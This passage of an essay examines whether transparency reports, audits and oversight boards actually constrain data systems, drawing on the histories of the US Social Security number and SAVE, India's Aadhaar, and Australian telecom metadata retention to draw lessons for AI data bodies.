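# Do safeguards on AI data bodies bind? Evidence from national ID, telecom retention and surveillance oversight

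## AI data bodies, mission creep and what makes a safeguard bind

An AI data body is an institution that collects, pools or gives access to data for building, running or supervising AI systems. A national data library, such as the one the UK government has promised, opens public datasets to researchers and companies. A health data space pools patient records across hospitals or countries. A company's chat logs record what people typed to its chatbot, and the company can use them to train the next model or look for misuse. A register of AI incidents collects reports of systems that failed or did harm, so that regulators and developers can learn from them.

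The people who set up AI data bodies usually promise to publish reports on how they use the data, let auditors in and answer to an independent board. Most of these bodies are young, and there is little direct evidence yet on whether the promises hold. Older data systems have a longer record. Governments that gave every resident an identity number or made phone companies keep customer records offered many of the same assurances, and the data was often later used for purposes nobody had mentioned at the start.

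### Mission creep

Mission creep is the spread of a data system to purposes or users beyond those it was set up for. Scholars more often call it "function creep", a phrase that hundreds of publications a year use as a criticism. The term had no thorough analysis until Bert-Jaap Koops's *The concept of function creep* (2021), which defines it as a change to the "proper activity" of a system that processes data. The change has to be "imperceptibly transformative", and Koops considers it open to dispute for that reason.

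In Koops's definition, a system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do, and a transformative change is a change of kind. A pension database that comes to cover twice as many pensioners has not been transformed, but one that detectives search for suspects has. Innovation transforms systems too, so the definition relies mainly on "imperceptibly" to distinguish creep. Koops objects to creep partly because of the new function itself and partly because people do not sufficiently acknowledge it as a transformation, so the discussion it calls for never happens. If a legislature debates a new use as a new use and then approves it, that is ordinary policy change, even if it is bad policy.

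That line is hard to draw, because mission creep can also happen through public legislation when the government denies that much is changing. Sweden did this with preventive surveillance, meaning surveillance of people whom the police do not yet suspect of a particular crime. An act of 1973 allowed phone tapping, on a court order, of foreigners whom the state believed to be members of terrorist organizations but could not deport. It usually affected no more than three people a year. After the murder of prime minister Olof Palme in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the measures to citizens and concluded that further exceptions were "out of the question". In 2007 the Security Service got a much wider mandate. The legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi, in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), describes how the government defended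 the change by arguing that the rules on foreigners already existed, so the new ones were not unprecedented.

Creep can also happen without any change to the system itself. *Function creep and privacy*, a study from the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, counts linking two systems with different functions as creep, as well as adding functions to one. This wider definition matters for AI data bodies because they often exist to join datasets that other institutions collected for their own purposes.

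Koops's remedy is for those responsible for a system to regularly check what it now does and discuss the effects. If it has crept, they should either argue openly that the change fits its purpose or take steps to make the change more acceptable. Arif Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, objects that this treats creep as an exception, when developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed and creep is how such systems normally operate. Kornweitz's main case is the World Food Programme, which kept biometric data on aid recipients in conflict areas and then announced a logistics partnership with Palantir, a data analytics company with ties to US intelligence. The programme maintained that Palantir had no access to the personal data. Red Crescent workers in Syria still feared retribution from the Assad government, because the possibility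 of access was enough to put them under suspicion.

The objection is strong for AI. If the stated purpose of a data pool is "research and innovation", almost no later use falls outside it, so comparing old and new purposes will reveal nothing. The idea of creep can still be useful, though. The Syrian workers could object because the database had a specific purpose, feeding people, that an intelligence use would have betrayed. Kornweitz's argument does show that a vague founding purpose makes every later check ineffective, and that it matters a good deal who gets to say what the purpose was.

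### Purpose limitation and the usual safeguards

The main legal answer to mission creep is purpose limitation. Under this principle, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires institutions to have "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" when they collect data, and forbids later processing that is incompatible with those purposes. As Kornweitz points out, it is often unclear what counts as incompatible and how to decide, and police and intelligence agencies with broad mandates can override the principle on grounds of national security.

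Such an override is one example of a side door, a lawful route to the data that the system's own safeguards do not cover. A health data pool's rules may bar police access completely, but they protect very little if a general criminal procedure law lets detectives demand the same records from the hospitals that supplied them.

Someone has to check whether an operator follows a purpose limitation. Operators usually offer some mix of a few safeguards. A transparency report is a periodic account of how often data was requested, searched or disclosed, and under what powers. For example, a phone company might publish the number of police requests for metadata, which records who called whom, when and from where, but not what they said. A privacy audit examines whether data handling meets a stated standard, and an outside firm, a state auditor or an inspector may carry it out. An oversight board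 is a standing body, formally separate from the operator, that reviews how the operator uses the system.

Any of these safeguards can be binding or merely declarative. A binding safeguard can stop or reverse a use of data that the operator wants, while a declarative one only states a limit or records its breach. If an operator follows its board's advice when that is convenient, this does not show that the board can stop anything, so the evidence comes from cases where the two disagreed.

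### The four links

For a safeguard to bind, four things have to hold, each resting on the one before:

1. Someone outside the operation sees the new use.
2. Someone has the standing to judge whether the use is allowed.
3. The judgment can be enforced, for instance by cutting off access, voiding a contract or ordering deletion.
4. The enforcement survives a change of law or staff.

A transparency report alone supplies only the first link. An audit can supply the first and part of the second, since the auditor judges, but only against the standard it was given. A board normally has the second link, and whether it has the third depends on a clause or two in its charter. Declarative safeguards are still useful because a published number can give a court or legislature the material it needs to act, but the binding force then comes from the court or legislature.

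The links form a chain, so strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. If, for illustration, each of the four links has a 90% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain has about a 66% chance of holding (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Making the first link perfect, with the fullest possible transparency report, raises that only to 73%. If the third link is missing, the chance is zero, however good the reporting.

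An invented case illustrates the missing third link. A group of hospitals pools its chest scans, along with patients' ages and postcodes, so that developers can train software to find tumors. Two years later, the pool's director sells access to an insurer that wants to predict which neighborhoods will cost it most. The pool's half-yearly transparency report lists the insurer among the new users. After reading the report and examining the agreement, the oversight board decides by six votes to one that pricing insurance is not diagnosis. The board's charter only requires the director to "consider" its opinions. The director does so, replies that the insurer's fee pays for the servers, and leaves the agreement in force.

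Nobody here has broken a rule. The publication, review and reply all took place as the founders promised, and the insurer still has the scans. If the charter instead made every access agreement void without the board's consent, the insurer would not get the scans, at least until the regional government rewrote the charter.

This kind of rewriting has happened before. In 2008 the Swedish parliament let the country's signals intelligence agency, the FRA, collect traffic from the cables that carry communications across the border. After a fierce public backlash, the government separated this military work from policing by letting the police and the Security Service receive relevant reports but not direct the collection. In 2013 they gained the power to direct it, and in exchange they were no longer to receive intelligence on matters under criminal investigation. In 2019 that limit was dropped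 too. The government argued that it would have forced the FRA to stop reporting on a planned terrorist attack as soon as the police opened a preliminary investigation into it. Under the weaker rule that replaced it, the police could receive the material but not use it in criminal investigations.

Naarttijärvi's Verfassungsblog essay calls such changes "safeguard rollbacks" and distinguishes them from creep because the purpose of the surveillance stays roughly the same while the protections around it weaken. Rollbacks also draw less attention because they tend to be technical amendments. The sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, is one device aimed at this fourth link. It shifts the work of persuasion from those who want to keep a limit to those who want to keep the power.

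### Why promises fail, and why outsiders may not notice

Economists and sociologists worked on versions of this problem long before anyone applied it to data. The best-known treatment in economic history is by Douglass North and Barry Weingast. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989) argues that rules a ruler can readily revise have very different effects from identical rules the ruler cannot revise. Their case is the English Crown. The Stuart kings raised money through "forced loans", which they repaid late and never on the agreed terms. Of the £111,891 borrowed in 1604–05, nominally for a year, £20,363 was still owed in December 1609. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's assent to change its agreements, and Parliament represented the sort of people who lent. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold in nine years.

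A ruler can make a promise credible either by building a reputation for keeping promises or by accepting constraints that leave no room to break them. North and Weingast argue that reputation rarely lasts, and a simple repeated game shows why. Suppose honest dealing is worth *b* to the ruler in every future year, and the ruler values next year's money at a fraction *δ* of this year's. Keeping promises is then worth *bδ*/(1 − *δ*), and the ruler will default if the one-time gain from doing so is larger. With *b* at 10 and *δ* at 0.9, keeping promises is worth 90. In a war that threatens the regime, when people most need the promises to hold, the ruler values the future less. If *δ* falls to 0.5, keeping promises is worth only 10, and a default that would bring in 50 becomes attractive, though it would have been foolish in peacetime.

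If the operator of a data system acts like the ruler in North and Weingast's account, its voluntary limits will hold in quiet years and fail after a terrorist attack, in a budget crisis or when a competitor pulls ahead. The medieval cases they cite suggest a second prediction. Edward I confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a large enough scale to give him another source of funds. Similarly, a company that needs its users' goodwill to get fresh data has a reason to keep to its limits, but that reason weakens once it has another supply.

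Historians have disputed the English evidence. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) describes critics' arguments that the most important reforms came before 1688 and that interest rates on government debt did not fall sharply afterwards. The article itself defends a constitutional explanation, but with a different set of reforms. David Stasavage's *Credible commitment in early modern Europe* (2002) offers a more useful correction for the study of safeguards. Adding veto points (bodies whose consent a government needs) can make its promises more credible, but whether it does so depends on the partisan interests in the society. On that view, an oversight board with a veto will do little to restrain the operator if its members want what the operator wants.

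The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied organizations that formally adopt safeguards but change little. American civil rights law forbids discrimination at work but is vague about what compliance requires, and managers filled the gap with policies, grievance procedures and special offices. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) argues that many of these are largely symbolic, and that lawyers and judges came to accept them over time as signs of fair treatment. The offices often had no real authority to change what managers did.

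*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999. Trained law students recorded every time a judge cited a workplace structure as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without asking whether the structure worked. Employers were much more likely to win in those cases, and the effect was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise leaned toward employees. In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, the company's harassment policy required the employee to complain first to her immediate supervisor, who was the alleged harasser. The court acknowledged this and still ruled for the company, remarking that "any reasonable policy will do".

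The statistics cannot fully establish whether a policy influenced a ruling, since a judge already inclined toward the employer may cite it as an afterthought. The researchers controlled for the type of claim, the stage of the case and the plaintiff's resources, among other things. They counted as deference only cases with no real scrutiny, which would tend to understate the effect.

Applied to data, Edelman's work suggests that boards and audits will multiply where the law on data use is vague, that many will lack authority, and that courts and regulators will gradually accept their existence as proof of compliance. A declarative safeguard can then do damage by persuading the one body that could have enforced a limit that no enforcement is needed. As an exception, Krieger and colleagues cite research in which federal compliance agreements raised the number of women and minority managers,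 while diversity training did little. Those agreements set numerical goals and timetables that companies had to answer for.

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* examines the rapid spread of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, well beyond company accounts and into medicine, teaching, technology and the environment. Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, traced the growth to political demands for accountability and described much of the result as ritual. Auditors usually inspect an organization's own system for controlling an activity, including its procedures, sign-offs and files, and seldom the activity itself, so the organization learns to produce good files. In a data system, one would expect audits to confirm that officers typed a reason code before every search without examining whether those officers should be searching the database at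 all.

These accounts differ on the courts. For North and Weingast, an independent judiciary was among the institutions that made the Crown's promises credible, whereas in Edelman's account judges had absorbed the outlook of the organizations they were judging. If an operator kept a limit through a real emergency when it was free to drop it, that would count against the first account. If a board without formal powers stopped something its operator badly wanted, that would count against the second. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's book, leaves open the conditions under which symbolic structures might work.

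## How national ID systems gained new uses

The US Social Security number and India's Aadhaar number each began with one administrative purpose. The US government used its number to record wages and calculate pensions. India's planners wanted Aadhaar to stop people from drawing welfare twice, or in the names of people who did not exist. Today it is hard to live in either country without the number. Lawmakers, judges and officials set limits on the use of both, but most of those limits failed.

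### The Social Security number, 1936 to 1976

The Social Security Board issued the first Social Security numbers in late 1936 so that employers could report each worker's earnings. The Board's first regulation, in 1937, barred staff from disclosing any record about anyone, and Congress wrote the rule into the Social Security Act in 1939. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts this history in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a ruling on the latest use of the data.

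The 1939 rule protected the Board's files but did not stop other agencies from asking people for their numbers. In November 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt, citing economy, signed Executive Order 9397, which required any federal agency creating a new system of permanent account numbers for individuals to use the Social Security number. Few agencies had much use for a common identifier until they had computers, but then it spread quickly. The civil service adopted the number for federal employees in 1961, and Congress made it the taxpayer's number the same year. The armed forces replaced their service numbers with it later in the decade, and a 1970 law led banks to collect it from their customers.

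In 1946 the Social Security Administration (SSA) replaced the Board and began printing "For Social Security purposes – not for identification" on new cards. This safeguard was purely declarative. No law backed the words, so a bank clerk who asked to see the card as identification broke no rule. The agency left the words off the design it introduced in 1972.

Section 7 of the Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal, state and local agencies from denying anyone a right, benefit or privilege for refusing to disclose their Social Security number. An agency that asks for the number must explain whether disclosure is mandatory, what law authorizes the request and how it will use the number. But Congress exempted disclosures required by federal statute, along with older record systems that already required the number by statute or regulation before 1975. These exemptions preserved most of the uses that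 had built up since 1943. Section 7 does not cover private companies.

Section 7 of the Privacy Act of 1974 could restrain an agency acting on its own, but Congress could still authorize new uses of the Social Security number, and it did so two years later. The Tax Reform Act of 1976 let states require the number for taxes, welfare, driver's licenses and vehicle registration, and declared conflicting earlier federal law "null, void, and of no effect".

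### Social Security records and the voter rolls

In all these steps, agencies collected the number from the people who held it. In 2025 the government instead connected SSA's own files to Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) system with a different purpose. Congress ordered SAVE's creation in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for certain public benefits. In the old version, according to the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), an agency typically entered one person's immigration number and SAVE searched DHS's own records. It could not search by Social Security number or handle a list of names, and it ordinarily had no information on people born in the US.

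In March 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14248 directed DHS to give state and local election officials a way to check voters' citizenship, and SSA to open its databases to them. The two agencies signed a letter agreement on May 15 and launched the new version of DHS's SAVE system a week later. A state can now upload a spreadsheet of its voters with names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. DHS passes the list to SSA, which compares it with its master file and returns match results and a citizenship code for each person. If the state supplied only the last four digits, SSA also gives DHS the full number. If the result is anything other than "citizen", the election office is supposed to ask the voter for proof.

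The citizenship code is the weak point. People who become citizens don't have to tell SSA until they want a new card or claim a benefit, so someone who got a card before naturalizing can still be listed as a noncitizen decades later.

Several safeguards covered this kind of use. Under the Privacy Act, an agency may share records for a "routine use" only if that use is compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected them, a form of purpose limitation. Before changing a system of records, an agency must publish a notice and allow at least 30 days for comment. A 1988 amendment requires a written agreement before agencies match records by computer. Congress specified that the amendment did not authorize a national data bank linking different agencies' records.

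DHS and SSA published no notice before launching the expanded system. *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (Joffe-Block, 2026) credits NPR with being the first outlet to report the scale of the expansion and the missing notices, so outside scrutiny came through a newsroom when it should have come through the notices. DHS's own privacy staff recorded in internal reviews from July and September 2025 that the new system was "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act and that gaps in SSA's citizenship data could produce false results, but the system kept running. The two agencies published their notices in October and November, after the League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had sued. The notices invited comments, but the system took effect at once.

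Sooknanan at first refused to suspend the system because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm. States then ran their voter rolls through it, and some of the League's members lost their registrations after SAVE wrongly identified them as noncitizens. On June 22, 2026, Sooknanan ruled that the new SAVE violated the Privacy Act, the Administrative Procedure Act and the Social Security Act's ban on disclosing Social Security numbers, and set it aside.

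For three months this looked like a binding safeguard. On July 8 Sooknanan declined to suspend the ruling and called the government's claims of harm "manufactured", according to EPIC's *Appeals court rejects Trump administration effort to reinstate SAVE voter purge database* (2026). On September 4 the appeals court also declined, two to one, partly because the government had raised its central Social Security Act arguments only after losing. That decision only kept the ruling in force during the appeal, although EPIC announced that the court had "upheld" it.

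At the government's request, the Supreme Court suspended Sooknanan's order on September 25, with three justices dissenting. The unsigned opinion in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) relies on a 1996 immigration law. Under Section 1373, "notwithstanding" any other law, no government body or official may restrict another from sending DHS information about anyone's citizenship or immigration status, or from receiving it. The majority inferred that Congress must also have authorized DHS to request the information, because otherwise an SSA official would have to break either the 1996 law or the privacy laws. On that reading, Section 1373 likely overrides every disclosure restriction the plaintiffs had relied on.

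Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson answered in dissent that Section 1373 stops people and agencies from imposing restrictions, and that a restriction in an act of Congress is imposed by neither. The majority called this distinction illusory, because someone always has to invoke the law to refuse disclosure. The majority can also point to a subsection that obliges DHS to answer states that ask about the status of "any individual", but that subsection does not specify which records DHS may use. Congress wrote Section 1373 mainly against cities that forbade their employees to report people to the immigration authorities, and SAVE then ran for 29 years without a link to Social Security records. If the majority is right, Section 1373 provides a way around the Privacy Act that Congress could not have addressed when it wrote the Act, because Section 1373 did not yet exist.

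The decision is a forecast of how the case will end, and the merits are undecided. Under the terms on the Supreme Court's docket, the suspension lasts through the appeal and any review by the justices. It ends automatically if they decline to hear the case. The docket showed no further entries through late November 2026.

Meanwhile, the government has begun a larger use. Executive Order 14399, issued in March 2026, directs DHS to compile a "State Citizenship List" for each state and send it there. In August, the Supreme Court let that work go ahead during a separate appeal (*Trump v. California*, 2026). The lists would draw on the Social Security database and other records, and states need not use them, according to Lucas (2026), in *Will Supreme Court Ruling Make It Harder for Noncitizens to Vote?*. States use SAVE to ask about their own voters, whereas the federal government would decide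 whom to put on these lists of citizens without a state having to ask.

### Aadhaar up to the 2018 judgment

India's government created Aadhaar without a statute. A Planning Commission notification set up the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) in January 2009. In 2010, UIDAI began issuing twelve-digit numbers to people after taking their photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. In a check called authentication, a ration shop can send UIDAI a customer's number and fingerprint and get back a yes or a no. In a fuller version called e-KYC, for "know your customer", UIDAI also returns the person's name, address and other details.

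In 2011 a parliamentary committee rejected the first bill to give Aadhaar a legal basis, but enrollment continued. The Supreme Court of India then set limits, ordering in September 2013 that nobody should suffer for lack of an Aadhaar number. In August 2015 it restricted the number's use to food rations and cooking fuel. That October it allowed its use in four more programs, including rural employment and pensions, on condition that Aadhaar stayed voluntary.

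Parliament overrode these orders with the Aadhaar Act of March 2016. Section 7 let the government require the number for any subsidy, benefit or service paid for from central funds, and about 252 schemes required it by late 2017. Section 57 let the state, companies and private persons use Aadhaar to establish someone's identity for any purpose, under any law or contract. The government also made the number compulsory for income tax through a finance act, for bank accounts through a change to the money-laundering rules, and for mobile phones through a telecom department circular.

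The upper house of Parliament had tried to prevent some of this by voting to delete Section 57. But the government had introduced the Act as a money bill, on which the upper house can only suggest changes, and the lower house rejected the suggestion the same day.

In September 2018 the Supreme Court decided the challenge to Aadhaar by four votes to one. The majority accepted the Act's passage as a money bill, upheld Section 7 for genuine welfare benefits and upheld the link with income tax. It struck down compulsory linking for bank accounts and phones, and barred schools from requiring the number for admission. It also struck down the part of Section 57 that let companies and individuals use Aadhaar, reasoning that a contract is not a law and that the clause exposed people's biometric and personal information to commercial exploitation. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, dissenting, would have struck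 down the entire Act because, in his view, the government had misused the money-bill procedure to bypass the upper house.

### How the limit came undone

The government responded to the judgment with legislation to replace the parts it had lost, first through an ordinance in March 2019 and then through an amending act that both houses passed that July. The act deleted Section 57 but allowed banks and phone companies to use Aadhaar authentication if the customer agreed, which restored much of the practice the court had stopped, without the compulsion. It also added a general clause under which UIDAI may let an organization perform authentication if another act of Parliament permits it, or if the organization needs it for a purpose that the central government prescribes "in the interest of State".

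That second route let the executive decide on new purposes instead of Parliament. The government used it in August 2020 to issue the Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance (Social Welfare, Innovation, Knowledge) Rules. Under these rules, ministries and state departments could apply to use authentication for good governance through digital platforms, preventing waste of welfare money, or "innovation and the spread of knowledge". On January 31, 2025, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology amended the rules so that other bodies could also apply, by submitting a proposal through the ministry responsible for their sector. The IT ministry gave e-commerce, travel, hospitality and health as examples of where private firms might use authentication.

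| Year | Instrument | Private or wider use | Who had to agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | Aadhaar Act, Section 57 | Anyone, under any law or contract | Lower house of Parliament |
| 2018 | Supreme Court judgment | Private use by contract ends | Four judges of five |
| 2019 | Amending act | Banks and phone companies, with consent; others for purposes the government prescribes | Both houses |
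| 2020 | Good Governance rules | Ministries and state departments | Central government, after consulting UIDAI |
| 2025 | Amendment to the rules | Private bodies, through a ministry | Central government, after consulting UIDAI |

The last column explains most of what happened. A private firm that wanted to use Aadhaar after the judgment needed an act of Parliament. Six years later it needed the approval of the ministry that UIDAI reports to. The government must lay its rules before Parliament, but they stand unless Parliament acts to annul them. In North and Weingast's terms, the ruler could now readily revise a rule that it previously could not. The court's reasoning made this easier. If the objection to a contract is that it is not a law, the government can answer it by passing a law, and if that law lets a ministry decide the permitted purposes, the ministry can keep adding more. A ruling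 that no private company may ever use the biometric database would have been much harder to get around.

Part of the judgment did last. The compulsory links to phones and bank accounts have not come back, and the rules now require consent and an alternative means of identification. A notification in the Gazette of India (2026) gives an example of an approval under the current rules. On March 3 the skills ministry announced that it would use authentication only to enroll and certify trainees and to identify trainers and examiners during assessments. It must get each person's consent and tell them about other accepted documents, and it may not deny a service to anyone who refuses authentication or cannot complete it.

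The purpose is specific and public, but the legal basis for checking the identity of an examiner at a vocational college is a clause about using digital platforms for good governance, which seems broad enough to cover almost any government service. UIDAI's new app, released in full in early 2026, extends Aadhaar's reach in another way. It lets people prove a single fact about themselves, such as being over 18, to a hotel or shop by QR code. This discloses much less than the photocopies that hotels used to keep, but it also makes it convenient for many more businesses to ask for proof.

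### Were the later uses open, voluntary and useful?

Both governments have a respectable defense. In India, Parliament passed the acts of 2016 and 2019, and the IT ministry published its plan for private authentication for comment in April 2023, nearly two years before adopting it. Indian law also requires consent. In the US, the Supreme Court majority accepted that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has a duty to answer states that ask about their voters. The department's *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026) said SAVE runs more than a million checks a day, most of them irrelevant to the plaintiffs. *Trump administration can use revamped voter screening tool for now, SCOTUS rules* (Lotz, 2026) quotes a post in which DHS's general counsel complained that the department had needed an emergency petition just to use government data to help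 states.

The claim of openness holds for some steps but not others. The American act of 1976 and the Indian act of 2019 largely pass Koops's test of open debate. The Aadhaar Act is a mixed case, since it was debated but the chamber that objected had no binding vote. The SAVE expansion does badly on the test. Congress did not consider it in 2025, and the law the government relies on dates from 1996 and does not mention voter rolls or Social Security files. If the Supreme Court eventually confirms the government's reading of that law, the new use will have been lawful all along, but still not openly legislated.

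SAVE is not voluntary for voters, who have no say in whether their state uploads its rolls. India does require consent, but this may not protect people much. The skills ministry accepts a bank or post office passbook with a photo, a voter card, a passport or a tax card instead of Aadhaar authentication. Most people now need an Aadhaar number to get a tax card, so that alternative often depends on Aadhaar too. Organizations that break the rules can face a penalty of up to ten million rupees. But only UIDAI can start proceedings, so a trainee whose college insists on a fingerprint depends on UIDAI to act.

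Of the claims made for the new SAVE, the claim that it is useful is the hardest to dismiss. Democracy Docket, an outlet founded by a Democratic election lawyer, reported in *In blow to Trump, federal judge blocks DHS from using citizenship database* that more than 67 million registered voters had gone through the system. It flagged only thousands of them, including some citizens. In Travis County, Texas, a quarter of the flagged voters had already proved their citizenship, according to evidence in the court case reported by The Washington Times (2026). The share who were citizens is at least that high, because the figure leaves out citizens who had never had to show papers. News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026) describes an examination of the program which found that 22% of the people it flagged were citizens. The other 78% are not all confirmed noncitizens,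 because some people never answer an official letter.

An error rate like that is tolerable in a first screen if somebody checks carefully afterwards. *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) describes a December 2026 report that reached roughly this conclusion, judging SAVE unreliable but valuable to election officials as an initial check. In *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It’s Not as Big a Deal*, Richer (2026), who used to run voter registration in Arizona's largest county, expects little effect on how elections run and perhaps a small improvement in the voter rolls. But valid voters lost their registrations because they did not reply to the follow-up letter, so the first screen in effect decided their cases. Federal law bars most states from systematic removals in the 90 days before a federal election, which limits the damage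 shortly before a vote. Jackson also took this bar as a reason to doubt that the government needed the system back so urgently.

The best evidence on Aadhaar concerns food rations. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), by Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, studied a randomized rollout of biometric authentication covering 15 million people in the state of Jharkhand. Authentication alone did not reduce the amount of grain that went missing. It made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household, and households that had not yet registered an Aadhaar number lost about a tenth of their benefits. Grain losses fell sharply once officials began using the transaction records to decide how much to send each shop, but the rations people received fell too. India's state auditor has also found faults in how UIDAI removes duplicate numbers.

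The Jharkhand result partly supports the government's case for using the database to distribute rations, the purpose that justified building it. The result doesn't apply to hotels or vocational examiners, which don't distribute rations. A ministry that wants to add them needs separate evidence that fingerprint checks solve a problem there.

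## How telecom records gained new users

Unlike the Social Security files and the Aadhaar database, which belong to governments, phone records belong to companies. Companies make them to connect calls and bill customers, and would delete many of them soon afterwards if they could. A government that wants these records for investigations can let police order a company to save one person's metadata for a limited time. Canadian law works this way, and an order lasts perhaps a month or 90 days, law professor Robert Diab told Global News. Or the government can pass a retention law, which makes every company keep every customer's metadata in case an investigator asks for it later.

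A retention law creates a store of data that would not otherwise exist, and the assurances about it mostly concern who may access the data. Australia promised to limit access to a short list of users, and the European Union promised that the data would be used only to fight serious crime. In both places the records were used by people and for purposes outside those limits, and almost all of that access was lawful.

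### What Australian companies must keep, and who may ask

In March 2015 Australia's parliament added a retention scheme to the country's main surveillance law, the Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979. The regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), describes the duties in *Telcos and law enforcement* (2025). Phone and internet companies must record who holds each account, where a communication came from and went to, its date, time, duration and type, and the location of the equipment. For a mobile call, they record both numbers, the length of the call and roughly where the phone was. They do not have to keep the content of messages or a customer's browsing history.

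Telecom companies must encrypt the records and hold them for at least two years. Many keep some records longer for their own business purposes.

Police do not need a judge's approval to see records that already exist. A telecom company hands them over once an authorized officer of an enforcement agency decides that disclosure is reasonably necessary to enforce the criminal law or a law that carries a fine, or to protect public revenue. Police forces can also request records to find a missing person. Fewer agencies can get records that a phone has yet to generate, such as its location over the coming weeks, and only for offenses punishable by at least three years in prison. Agencies do need a warrant to look for a journalist's source, and they obtained one in 2024–25, according to the Department of Home Affairs' annual report on the use of these powers, *Telecommunications (Interception and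 Access) Act 1979 and Part 15 of the Telecommunications Act 1997* (2026).

Because the threshold was so low, the main protection was the list of agencies that could obtain records. Before 2015 any body that enforced fines or collected public money could qualify, and 63 agencies obtained records in the last year of the old rules. Section 110A of the amended act kept access for the police forces, the crime and anti-corruption commissions, and a few other named agencies. The Australian parliamentary committee that examined the bill described its aim, at its simplest, as restricting access to the retained data. A year later Home Affairs reported that the number of agencies had fallen to 20.

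The first draft of the list left out the securities and competition regulators, but they lobbied the committee and were added before it became law, Gizmodo Australia reported at the time. By January 2016, 61 agencies were asking for access, according to iTnews, an Australian technology news site that obtained their names through a freedom of information request. The act also lets the minister add an agency by declaration for 40 sitting days of parliament. Corrective Services NSW, which runs the prisons of New South Wales, used records in 2023–24 and 2024–25, and had such a declaration in 2024–25.

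Still, the list worked as a safeguard if judged only by which agencies gained access through it. In 2024–25, ten years after the law passed, 21 agencies authorized access to existing records. The prison service made 12 of the more than 364,000 authorizations.

### The side door in section 280

A different statute, the Telecommunications Act 1997, governs what phone companies may tell outsiders. It makes disclosing customers' affairs a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, with exceptions that include section 280. In the version in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Telecommunications Act 1997* (2025), paragraph (1)(a) requires a warrant for disclosures connected with the operation of an enforcement agency. Paragraph (1)(b) allows disclosure in "any other case" if it is "required or authorised by or under law".

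Many public bodies have such a law. A council's governing statute may let it demand documents when it investigates an offense, and a coroner can compel evidence about a death. These statutes don't need to mention phones. Section 280 takes its definition of an enforcement agency from the interception act, so a body that is not on the list does not count as one. It therefore needs only a general power to demand documents, where the police would need a warrant. That requirement rarely affects the police, because they have a separate way to get records without a warrant.

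Phone companies noticed first because they received the requests. In November 2018 their industry association, Communications Alliance, gave parliament a list of about 60 bodies that had sought metadata outside the scheme, and by July 2019 it had added another 27. Communications Alliance (2019) described councils using the records to pursue traffic offenses, illegal tree removal, rubbish dumping and people who put up posters. The animal welfare charity RSPCA, the Environment Protection Authority, state coroners, and bodies dealing with vets, fishing and mining had also requested records. Several had lost access in 2015 and now relied on their own statutes instead. iTnews' *PJCIS slams loophole used by councils, others for telco metadata access* later put the total at more than 100.

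The association had a financial reason to complain, because listed agencies reimburse companies for answering requests and many unlisted bodies refused to. Its lists also count the bodies that asked, without showing how many received anything. But the facts were not in serious dispute, and Home Affairs' claim that 20 agencies had access was true only of requests under the interception act.

Bodies that used section 280 avoided the other protections as well as the list. Communications Alliance pointed out that they had no duty to weigh the customer's privacy, keep a record of the request or report it to parliament. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who inspects the listed agencies' records, had no records from these bodies to inspect. The 2015 law required Telstra, the largest phone company, to encrypt the customer data it retained. Telstra told parliament that some of the bodies using section 280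 asked for too much data and might be storing it unencrypted, according to iTnews' *Telstra worried about how data retention scope-creepers store what they extract*.

A phone company's legal department therefore decided who got its records, and had to work out whether, for example, a fisheries officer's statute compelled the company to answer. The company broke the law if it disclosed records without a valid power, and might also break it by refusing a valid demand.

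This is an unusual kind of mission creep, because councils had already obtained phone records before 2015. Companies now had to keep two years of records on everyone, however, and the public had accepted this larger store partly on the understanding that fewer bodies would see it. Parliament had restricted only one route to the records, and others remained open.

One rule in the 2015 package did apply to the data itself, and it shows how hard such a rule is to write. Parliament barred parties to civil lawsuits from obtaining, by subpoena or court order, records that a company keeps "solely" to comply with the retention law. The bar does not apply if the company also keeps the records for billing. In an example from Communications Alliance, if a company keeps a record for six months for its own purposes, a litigant can get it during those six months but not during the remaining eighteen months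 of the retention period. If the company keeps it for seven years, the litigant can get it for all seven. Whether a litigant can get a record therefore depends on how each company runs its databases. The bar also covers only civil cases, so it did not affect the councils.

### The 2020 review and the promised repeal

The retention law required parliament's intelligence and security committee to start reviewing the scheme by April 2019, and the committee reported in October 2020. Its chair, a member of the governing coalition, blamed section 280's "exceptionally broad language" for the access that had worried the committee. The main proposals, listed in *Parliamentary Speech* (Hastie, 2020), included repealing section 280(1)(b) while keeping the paragraph for enforcement agencies. The committee also wanted to limit access to retained data to missing persons, voluntary disclosures and offenses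 punishable by at least three years in prison. It did not propose changing the two-year retention period.

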